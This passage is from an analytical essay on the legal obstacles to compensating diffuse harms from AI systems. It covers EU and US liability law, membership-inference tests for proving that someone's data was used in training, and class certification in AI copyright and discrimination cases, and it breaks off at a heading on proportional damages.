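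The directive eases the burden of proof in several ways. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect or a causal link when the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

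Disclosure could be valuable even for diffuse harms, because a developer's test results might show how often its assistant is wrong. But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. People can't claim under it for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone.

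This rules out the spare-part user, the rejected job applicant and the person whose résumé is in a training dataset. If the wrong part flooded someone's kitchen, the damage would count, but the owner might still have to argue that bad advice is a product defect. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. It is unclear whether courts will treat a chatbot's advice the same way.

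The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered more kinds of loss. It dealt with fault-based claims and let national law decide which losses count, so in some countries it might have helped people who had suffered discrimination or lost money. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

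The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment software. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. A rejected applicant could have obtained evidence of bias more easily, but would have had to show separately that the biased score led to the rejection. The presumption would not have helped the spare-part user, who cannot prove that the output caused the damage.

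### The AI LEAD Act

Of the American proposals, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in September 2025 by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, comes closest to covering diffuse harm. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a wasted $30 would count. It treats testing and the selection of training data as part of a product's design, so users could sue over tests the developer skipped. They would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Because this concerns the model in general, they could use evidence from many users to show it.

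Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) identifies four routes to liability in the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Each requires the claimant to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. In negligent design cases, a court could infer a defect and its causal role without proof of a specific fault, but only if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not due solely to other causes.

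A case where a chatbot urged a child to hurt themselves might meet the first condition, but a case where someone bought the wrong spare part would not, because four out of five such buyers would have bought it anyway. The second condition is just as hard to meet, because other causes alone led those four to buy the part, and nobody knows which buyers they are.

The bill's sponsors were concerned with severe injuries. Its findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill as a way to protect children online. Drug and Device Law Blog objects that the bill cited such harms as fact before any court had established liability in the chatbot cases. Some of these cases have progressed under existing law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the court let a product liability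 claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead and accepted that a chatbot app could be a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

The AI LEAD Act is still a proposal. In August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

If Congress did pass it, the bill would help spare-part users mainly with the cost of suing. It would prohibit terms of service that waive users' rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. It would also let groups of people sue together and recover reasonable lawyers' fees. The 5 million users could then bring their claims in one case, but the chance that any one of them lost money because of the assistant would still be only one in five.

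## Proving that someone's data was used in training

People who object to a model being trained on their writing or personal records have to prove that it was, usually with only the model as evidence. Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text.

### From word probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training texts. The model should therefore be slightly better at predicting a text from its training data than a similar text from elsewhere.

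In the simplest test, the tester runs the model over the disputed text, records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. If the tokens in a four-token sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the average logarithm is about −1.38, which corresponds to a typical probability of 25% per token. The tester chooses a threshold, say −1.5, and concludes that the developer trained the model on any text that scores above it.

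This score depends heavily on how predictable the text is. A standard contract clause scores well even if the model was never trained on it, and an original poem may score badly even if it was. Better tests correct for this with a reference model that was not trained on the text:

score = average log probability under the disputed model − average log probability under the reference model

A court also needs to know the test's false-positive rate, the share of unused texts that it wrongly flags as used. If a test flags 40% of the texts a developer used, a positive result is strong evidence if the test flags only 1% of unused texts, but no evidence if it flags 40% of those too. Even a low rate produces many false positives when many people run the test. If 100,000 authors tested books that the developer never used, a 1% rate would give about 1,000 of them a positive result.

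### Why outsiders struggle to establish the false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot establish this false positive rate for a commercial model. For a given book, the rate is how often the book would still have scored this high if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring that would require training such models. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the training.

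Testers have instead measured how often a test flags other texts that the developer cannot have used, such as articles written after it collected its data. This gives the false-positive rate for those texts, which may differ from the rate for the disputed book. In an extreme case, half of the models trained without the book might still predict it perfectly by chance, while none would predict any other unused text perfectly. Testing on the other texts would then give a false-positive rate of zero, although the rate for this book is 50%.

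Newer texts also differ from older ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. WikiMIA, a well-known benchmark for these tests, labels Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as used in training and pages about events after 2023 as unused. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a program that classified pages by their words alone, without querying a model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 94.7% of the "used" pages, compared with 43.2% for the best published test. Similar programs also beat the published tests on seven other benchmarks. High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show that a test can detect training, since it may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones.

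Choosing texts from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date makes the two groups more alike, but it only helps people who published in that short period. The developer may also have collected their kind of text months before the official cutoff.

Authors could also compare a published work with their own unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues point out that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability in the text than "Leo Osborne", because so many other people have written about Harry Potter.

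A rough estimate of the false-positive rate can be far off, as the WikiMIA result shows, so it may not be enough even for a civil court, which only has to decide what is more likely than not. The tests also look much weaker when used and unused texts are matched more carefully. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared used and unused texts of similar quality, date and vocabulary. The best of the 18 tests scored a used text above an unused one 68% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

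### The OLMo 2 experiment

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) obtained a model that had certainly never trained on the disputed texts. Zhang and colleagues say outsiders lack such a model, but Banaei's team could obtain one because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models and the order in which the models process it. The experiment used the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters. The institute had trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training.

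The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from the arXiv repository, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source and were about equally long and equally hard for the model to predict. The researchers randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data and left out the other. They then repeated the mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, except that the inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. For comparison, they used the institute's own model, which was trained without these insertions.

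The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document once and a search of the earlier training data had found no substantial overlap. The new model's gain in average log probability over the twin was 0.0221 larger for the inserted document than for its partner, which corresponds to token probabilities about 2% higher. Training clearly left a trace, since the inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of the pairs.

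The trace was too small to identify most individual documents. Its size varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average effect. A threshold that flagged 1% of the unused documents flagged only 3.8% of the used ones.

Two changes improved detection. The first was to adjust each document's score for the noise in its token probabilities, since an average over a short or erratic text is less reliable. The second was to set a separate threshold for each type of document. Unused arXiv papers tend to score highly, so with a single threshold they determine the cutoff for every other type. The table shows the share of documents used in training that were detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

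| Reference model | Basic test | Basic test, separate thresholds | Noise-adjusted test | Noise-adjusted test, separate thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The twin | 3.8% | 16.5% | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| Model trained on the same data in a different order | 3.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Published model from before mid-training | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

None of the tests without a reference model caught more than 1.6%, and guessing would catch 1%.

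Results also varied by type of text. With separate thresholds and the twin as reference, the basic test caught 52% of the Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. The test caught more arXiv papers when the model had trained on them repeatedly, rising from about 14% of those it had trained on twice to 41% of those it had trained on four times and 79% of those it had trained on eight times. These last figures are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

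Training the models further to turn them into assistants, as developers normally do, erased little of the evidence. After the researchers put both models through the institute's procedure for this, 89% of the average effect remained.

### What this means for one author and for a group

How much a positive result proves for a single author depends on how likely it already was that the developer had used the text. With the basic test, a positive result is 3.8 times as likely for a used document as for an unused one. It would raise a 50% chance that the text was used to 79%, but a 5% chance only to 17%. For a positive result to show that the developer more likely than not used the text, the author needs other evidence that already puts the chance above about 21%. With the best version of the test, about 3% would be enough.

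A novelist whose book was on a pirate website that the developer downloaded might have such evidence, but the writer of an obscure blog probably doesn't. With the basic test, 96 out of 100 authors whose text the developer used would get a negative result.

A group can do much better because the random differences between documents partly cancel out. The number of matched pairs a group needs is roughly

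n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

Here d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation, or 0.0221 / 0.0309. The other two numbers correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real use (80% power). The result is about 12.1, so the group would need 13 pairs. It would need 14 if the reference were the model trained in a different order, and 87 if it were the published earlier model. One journalist with hundreds of articles could count as a group.

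**A positive result for a group shows that the developer used at least some of its texts, but not which ones.** So the authors, like the spare-part users, could not say which of them were affected. The figure of 13 pairs also depends on the developer having used every text in the collection. If it used only half, the average effect would halve and the group would need about four times as many pairs.

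The harder problem is finding comparable texts that the developer did not use. In the experiment, training on some arXiv papers made other arXiv papers easier to predict. Unused papers gained 0.0421 relative to the twin, more than the extra 0.0232 from training on the paper itself. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as used more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not fix this. A publisher that planned ahead could flip a coin for each new article to decide whether to keep it offline, though other websites might still quote the published ones.

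Near-copies cause similar errors. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested news articles that were not in a model's training data but had near-copies in it. A test with a supposed false-positive rate of 1% flagged 99.7% of these articles as training data. The error matters little to a journalist if the near-copy was their own article, republished by another site with small changes, because the developer still used their work. It matters much more if the near-copy was someone else's article based on the same press release.

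A developer could use a test's false positives to discredit it in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a hypothetical trial in which an investigator presents a test with a low overall false-positive rate. The company responds with records that closely resemble the disputed ones but that it certainly did not use, and the test flags those too. In their experiments, mostly on image models, the false-positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the overall rate.

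A text's fame can also be mistaken for evidence that a model was trained on it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exactly how often sentences from novels and other well-known works appeared in the training data of two families of open models. Below about a thousand copies, extra copies left only a faint trace. Above that, the sentences were famous lines common in both sets of data, so the study could not separate the effect of training on the original from general familiarity. It tested single sentences, mostly 10 to 16 words long, which contain much less evidence than a whole document.

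The OLMo 2 result is also limited because it comes from one small model and one late stage of training, and because the researchers added the analysis of collections after fixing their original plan. Larger models may be somewhat easier to test. Shi and colleagues, who used different tests, found that detection improved from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and levelled off at 32 billion. But an outsider has no twin of a commercial model, and many chatbots return words without their probabilities. Developers can also weaken these tests by rewording texts before training, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*.

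### Planted strings and watermarks

Authors who act before a developer collects their work can avoid an unknown false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to every article. The site could hide the number in the page's code, where web scrapers would find it but readers would not. Later, the site compares the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to other numbers the site might have picked.

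If the developer never used the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in this ranking, so its chance of landing in the top k of N numbers is at most k/N. For example, if a rank in the top 10 of 1,000 counts as evidence of training, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The calculation doesn't require a reference model or knowledge of the training data, but it is valid only if the site chose the number at random and nobody else copied it.

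The test can miss real use even if its false-positive rate is low. A number that appears once may leave too faint a trace, and a developer may delete it when cleaning up web pages before training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous markers, including patterns in computer code, and calculates that a positive result could favour use by 73 to 1. That figure comes from simulations, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on real models.

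A watermark spreads the signal through the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the author's software slightly favours green words. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about 9. The probability of this by chance is less than one in a trillion.

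They report that a watermark is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. That share is realistic if a company adapts a model to a small collection of documents. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 5% is far more than any single author has written. Many writers would also refuse to let software choose their words. Neither method helps with texts that developers have already collected.

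### Getting a model to repeat the text

Verbatim extraction works on existing texts. The tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as evidence if the passage is long and distinctive and the prompt does not reveal the rest. They put a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate by dividing the number of prompts tried by the number of equally plausible continuations. For several sentences of original prose, there are so many plausible continuations that the rate is practically zero.

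Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data. The estimated rate was 1.84% for passages written after the developer had collected its data, so about a quarter of the matches could have occurred because the text was easy to predict. The true share might be higher, since newer pages may be harder to predict for other reasons. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that a passage was used in training, but few authors will get one.

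Popular books give better results. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from commercial models, including parts of *The Hobbit* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cooper and colleagues examined Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters are public, comparing each book they tested with a later one by the same author. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Someone who could only prompt the model could expect to recover 12.3% of the book with up to 100,000 attempts per passage.

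They found almost no such evidence for another book, *Killer Instinct*, although it was also in the training data. Failing to extract a text therefore doesn't show that the developer left it out. The method mainly helps authors whose books appear in many places online, and does little for people whose texts appeared there only once.

### The developer's own records

A developer's records can prove whether someone's data was used, without any statistical analysis. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. Records can also show which works a developer used. If the developer kept a searchable copy of its training data, checking a million names or titles takes little more work than checking one, which is a great advantage when the harm is spread across many people.

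Claimants have difficulty getting access to the evidence. A US federal court normally orders a company to hand over documents only after the claimant has filed a complaint that states a plausible claim. Even then, the company can object that a search would be too expensive or would expose trade secrets. The public summaries of training data that EU law requires can help claimants work out where to look, but they don't have to list individual works.

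Membership tests may be more useful during an investigation than at trial. Rezaei and Liu suggest using them to help collect further evidence. A positive result for a group of authors could help persuade a judge to order a search of the developer's records, which would show whose work the developer used. A false positive would then do much less damage, because the records would correct it.

The approach fails if the records no longer exist. A US federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company had a duty to preserve them and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A developer that routinely deleted its training data before it had reason to expect a lawsuit would not face that penalty.

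## Getting a class action certified

A class action would let the 5 million spare-part users share one set of lawyers and one expert analysis of the assistant. First a judge has to certify the class, which means allowing the case to proceed as a class action. Certification would give the company a strong reason to settle, because it would face one large claim instead of individual claims worth $6 each.

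### What the judge checks

US federal courts certify class actions under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must be too large for its members to sue together in an ordinary lawsuit, a requirement that widespread harms easily meet. The members must share at least one question of law or fact. The people who sue must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone else fairly.

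The answer to the shared question must help decide every member's claim. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discriminating against them in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left most of these decisions to local managers, so different women might have missed promotions for quite different reasons. The Supreme Court held that the women had no common question and rejected the class.

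If members want damages, the common questions must also predominate over the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the members had all been exposed to asbestos, but in different ways, for different periods and with different effects on their health. The Supreme Court held that these differences outweighed what they had in common. In practice, a judge considers how much of the trial would be about the defendant's conduct and how much about individual members.

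Finally, the court needs to know who is in the class, because the result binds every member who doesn't opt out. Federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania require a reliable and practical way to identify members. Those in California and other western states have no separate requirement, though difficulty identifying members can still come up when they consider predominance.

A case can go on for years before failing this requirement. In 2012 web users began suing Google over tracking cookies they said it had improperly placed in their browsers. Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that defended Google, reports that a judge refused to certify the class in August 2026, more than 14 years later. One reason was that the users had not shown how to identify the people affected, according to Mealey's *Class Certification, Sanction Motions Denied In 14-Year-Long Case Against Google* (2026).

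### One algorithm, many different answers

Wilf-Townsend argues that AI affects certification in two opposite ways. One is that decisions become more uniform when a single algorithm replaces many human decision-makers. If software had ranked Wal-Mart's employees for promotion, the women could have asked whether the ranking was biased, and the answer would have been the same for all of them. Early examples include lawsuits over software used in rent-setting, consumer lending and home insurance.

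AI can also make people's claims less alike, when it lets a company replace something uniform with something personal. If a manual lists the wrong spare part, every reader sees the same mistake. But an AI assistant has a separate conversation with each user, so the court may have to find out what it recommended in each one, how confidently, and whether the user had described the machine correctly. Another AI model could help sort the conversations, but Wilf-Townsend notes that courts have often been reluctant to rely on statistical reasoning in class actions.

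*Mobley v. Workday*, the age discrimination case about recruitment software, shows both effects. The employers that rejected Mobley may have had nothing in common except Workday's software. In 2024 the court let him sue Workday as the employers' agent. This made a joint case much easier, because suing the employers would have meant many separate cases about how each had used the software. Wilf-Townsend describes this as moving liability upstream, to a company whose conduct affected everyone.

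In 2025 the judge found that the applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40. Workday objected that they had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, but the judge did not stop the case at that stage for this reason. The ruling is weaker than a certification under Rule 23. US age discrimination cases instead use collective actions, in which a judge first applies a lenient test and examines the differences between applicants more closely later. Workday's pending request to break up the group will require that closer look. Workday argues that many applicants may never have been scored by the AI, which would distinguish them from those who were.

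People also have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class under Rule 23 includes everyone who doesn't opt out. About 15,000 people have joined Mobley's case, probably a small fraction of those who could. In a case about $30, hardly anyone would fill in a form to join.

### Making the use of a tool unlawful in itself

Lawmakers can remove individual questions by dropping the need to prove causation, as *Baker v. CVS* illustrates. Massachusetts forbids employers to use lie detectors on job applicants and requires a notice of the ban on application forms. Brendan Baker applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS and recorded a video interview, which software allegedly analysed for signs of honesty. He sued, arguing that the software was an illegal lie detector and that CVS had not given the notice. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

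Baker did not have to show that the software was the reason he wasn't hired. The main questions were whether it counted as a lie detector and whether CVS had given the notice, and the answers would be the same for every applicant who went through the same process. The statute also sets minimum damages of $500 per violation, so a court would not have to work out what each person had lost.

Under such a rule, a company may have to pay even if its tool harmed nobody, which could discourage it from using tools that are better than the people they replace. Class members would still need standing in federal court. But for a harm that is real and hard to trace, this may be the only rule a class can enforce.

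### Why training claims are easier than output claims

Nguyen and Porter, writing about copyright class actions in a New York University law journal, distinguish "input" claims, which are about copying works to train a model, from "output" claims, which are about what the model later produces for users.

Input claims concern the copying of works for training. The developer does this before any user is involved, and it generally treats all the works in much the same way. An output claim depends on what a user typed, what the model returned, and how closely that output resembled a particular work. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, so the two authors would have similar input claims but very different output claims. Nguyen and Porter accept that output classes will be harder to certify because their claims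 require individual evidence and face individual defences.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The most important ruling on an AI copyright class so far concerns books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows copying without permission, but that the pirated copies were unlawful. Anthropic was liable for those copies whether or not it had trained a model on them, which greatly simplified the claim because authors didn't have to prove that their books were in a training set.

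In July the judge considered three possible classes in the *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

| Proposed class | Books copied | Information about the books | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibGen and PiLiMi | About 7 million files from two pirate libraries | Catalogues with titles, authors and ISBNs (standard book numbers) | Certified |
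| Books3 | 196,640 files from a third pirate library | File names, some as vague as "math" | Refused |
| Scanned books | Printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned | Anthropic's purchasing records | Refused, mainly because the scanning was fair use |

Anthropic had downloaded the LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues itself. The LibGen catalogue gave each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so experts could check whether Anthropic's copy matched the catalogue entry. Anthropic objected that the catalogues contained mistakes, but its own expert's evidence suggested an error rate below 1%. The judge certified the class on condition that the authors' lawyers produce a complete list of the books.

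The class covered only books that had an ISBN or an Amazon product number and had been registered promptly with the US Copyright Office. Registration helped to identify the owners and entitled them to statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, so nobody had to prove an individual loss. Some books have several owners, such as an author and a publisher, but the judge expected few disputes and allowed only one payment per book.

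Anthropic also argued that paying $150,000 for each of 5 million books, or $750 billion in total, would be ruinous. The judge replied that the size of a company's potential liability is not a reason to refuse a class, since otherwise a company could escape by copying more. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification but settled for $1.5 billion before the court ruled, so no appeals court has said whether the judge was right.

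### Who gets the Anthropic money

The final list has 482,460 works, about one for every 15 downloaded files. The files included duplicates and books that did not meet the conditions. The payment of about $3,000 per work, before costs and fees, is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By default, author and publisher split the payment equally, according to Penguin Random House's *Bartz v Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors*. The class's lawyers get roughly $101.5 million, as Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reported.

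Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, and people had validly opted out for only 1,802. In a 2019 study of consumer class action settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission found a median claim rate of 9%. Authors had an unusually large sum to collect, and the settlement administrator could contact someone about almost every book.

The class excluded federal employees and authors who had not registered their books in time. Some Italian publishers and others asked the court to widen it, without success. People outside the class can still sue, but an author without a timely registration cannot claim statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss. Members gave up their claims about Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims about what its models produce and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

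The court gave final approval in July 2026. Two groups of lawyers appealed, but only over the fees (Mealey's, *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic*, 2026). The settlement's website listed 15 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments on undisputed claims (Anthropic Copyright Settlement, *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*). Members will receive roughly 70% at first and the rest later, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027 (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic*, 2026).

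### The class action against Google

Authors and artists have been trying to bring a class action against Google since 2023. Their case has been much slower, but it is a better test of training claims because it doesn't depend on one batch of pirated files.

Defining the class has been difficult from the start. In April 2025, Judge Eumi Lee rejected a "fail-safe" class, one that includes only people with a valid claim, in a lawsuit against Google (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit*, 2025). If Google won, such a class would have no members, so the people who had hoped to benefit could sue again. Lee was willing to accept a class of everyone in the US who owned the copyright in a work that Google had used to train its generative models.

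That definition is objective, but applying it requires knowing which works Google used. In September 2025 the judge dismissed claims about 10 Google models because the authors and artists had not connected their works to those models (Bloomberg Law, *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). Two months later Google complained that the plaintiffs had changed the class definitions again, adding two new classes and three subclasses (Bloomberg Law, *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit*, 2025).

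At a hearing in February 2026, the authors and artists argued that the whole case was about one claim, that Google had systematically copied works without permission. Google replied that it had obtained the works legitimately (Miller, 2026, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*). Google holds a vast number of licences for content on its platforms. Whether a licence permits training may depend on its wording, and some owners in the class may have granted one while others did not. Judge Lee asked whether separate classes could deal with these differences. The question did not arise in *Bartz*, because the works came from pirate libraries, which had no right to license them.

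Judge Lee had still not ruled on certification by 19 October 2026, when both sides opposed a request by textbook authors to join the case and lead their own subclass. Google argued that the textbook authors' points about textbooks supported its view that ownership, licences and damages must be proved separately for each work, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). The judge is due to hear the request in January 2027. Another early case, brought by artists against Stability AI and other image-generation companies, will not have its certification hearing until September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

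### Can courts certify most AI copyright classes?

Cindy Chang argues that courts cannot properly certify most AI copyright classes that seek actual damages, meaning compensation for proven losses. Each work would require separate proof of whether the developer used it, how it affected the model, and what harm the owner suffered. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so even finding out whether a work was used may take a separate investigation. Owners can seek statutory damages without proving a loss, but Chang considers the registration requirement unfair to creators who produce many works or have little money.

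Nguyen and Porter think training claims are exactly what class actions are for, because the developer did functionally the same thing to everyone and creators can only stand up to companies worth billions as a group.

Chang wrote before any court had decided whether to certify an AI copyright class. *Bartz* shows that such a class can be certified, but Chang's argument largely allows for this one, because its members could claim statutory damages and did not have to prove use in training. The result was also unfair in the way Chang predicted, since authors who had not registered their copyrights got nothing. Judge Alsup disagreed with Chang on one point, though the certification did not depend on it. He thought the class could prove even actual losses with common evidence, because AI companies buy books at standard prices and don't negotiate over each one.

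*Bartz* supports Nguyen and Porter's view that a court can deal with mass copying in one case. It is weaker evidence about training, which the judge had found lawful before he certified the class. Nguyen and Porter expected that a settlement would probably cover outputs as well as inputs and might lead to a licensing system for future use. Anthropic's settlement covers only past inputs and does not license future use.

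The Google case should show whether the idea works for training itself. If the judge requires separate evidence about each licence, that will support Chang's view of most of these cases. Chang proposes that courts certify a class for particular issues only. For example, one trial could decide whether a model was trained on protected works, and leave licences and losses for later. This would save a lot of repeated work, but owners with small claims would still have to prove the remaining issues individually, which many could not afford. Chang also suggests appointing neutral technical experts to help judges.

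### Certifying the spare-part users

The spare-part users could easily show a common question. They all used the same assistant, and whether its developer should have tested it is the same question for each of them. They also each lost the same amount, $30.

Finding the people who received bad advice might also be manageable. If the developer's chat logs show which part the assistant recommended for which machine, they could serve the same purpose as the pirate libraries' catalogues. The logs wouldn't always show who bought the part, but users could report that on a claim form.

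**The class would probably fail certification because of causation.** Nobody could identify the members of a class limited to the 1 million real victims, while a class of all 5 million would consist mostly of people the company had not harmed.

In 2018, a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a class with a much smaller share of uninjured members. Union-sponsored benefit plans had sued on behalf of a class of buyers, accusing a drug company of keeping a cheaper version of its bowel medicine off the market. About 10% of the class was uninjured because they would have bought the branded medicine anyway, compared with 80% uninjured in the spare-part example. The court saw no practical way to identify those buyers without examining members individually. The US Supreme Court agreed to consider in a separate case whether a damages class can include uninjured people, but dismissed that case in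 2025 without deciding the question.

The users could try to make causation a common question by relying on statistics. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers at a pork plant use average times from a sample to show how long they had spent putting on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual lawsuit. But a spare-part user who sued alone and showed only a one-in-five chance of causation would lose, and so would a class of all 5 million users relying on the same figure.

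Users might do better to seek a court order instead of damages. Rule 23 lets a class ask for an order that applies to everyone, such as one requiring the developer to test the assistant, without the court having to identify the victims. But the people who sue would have to show that the assistant was likely to harm them again, which is hard for someone who now knows not to trust it. If they won, the developer would have to spend the $10 million on testing but would not have to compensate users for the $30 million they had already lost.

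A different law could make damages possible. Suppose a statute prohibited offering repair advice through an untested assistant and entitled each user who bought a wrong part to a fixed $100. The users would not have to prove that the assistant caused their purchase, so a judge could certify the class much more easily, at least in a state court that did not require every member to show a concrete harm. But the company would owe $500 million for $30 million of harm. A fixed payment of $6 per user would match the total harm.

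## Setting damages when individual victims cannot be identified

If a court ordered the developer to pay $6 to each of the 5 million spare-part users, the total would equal the $30 million of harm its assistant caused, and the court would not have to identify the real victims. Wilf-Townsend calls this kind of harm a probabilistic wrong, meaning that statistics can show that some members of a group were harmed but not which ones.

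### Charging for the total harm

The idea comes from David Rosenberg's *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), which discusses people exposed to asbestos or to DES, a drug that doctors once gave to pregnant women. Rosenberg argued that such people often couldn't prove which illnesses a product had caused, and that separate lawsuits cost too much to attract lawyers. His proportionality rule would make a manufacturer pay for the share of injuries that its product caused. Courts would hear the claims as class actions and could award fixed sums from a schedule instead of assessing each person's loss.

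For one person, the rule gives

damages = p × L

where L is the person's loss and p is the chance that the defendant caused it. In the spare-part example, p is one in five and L is $30, which gives the $6. The developer then saves money by testing.

The developer also gains from partial improvements. If it prevented half of the losses that the assistant causes, it would be responsible for 500,000 of the remaining 4.5 million. The chance that the assistant caused a given user's loss would fall to one in nine, and the developer's bill would fall to $15 million. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, it would pay nothing with or without the improvement.

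The rule has to cover strong claims as well as weak ones. If the assistant had caused 3 million of the 5 million losses, each user would get $18 under the rule, or $90 million in total. If courts awarded proportional damages only when the chance of causation was below 50%, and the full $30 when it was above, the developer would pay $150 million for $90 million of harm. People with fairly good claims therefore get less under Rosenberg's rule than they do now.

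Some users may have better evidence than others. Suppose 100,000 of the real victims have chat logs in which the assistant talks them out of buying the right part. A court could keep the developer's total payment at $30 million but award these users $30 each, or $3 million, and divide the other $27 million among the remaining 4.9 million users, who would get about $5.51 each.

### Objections to proportional damages

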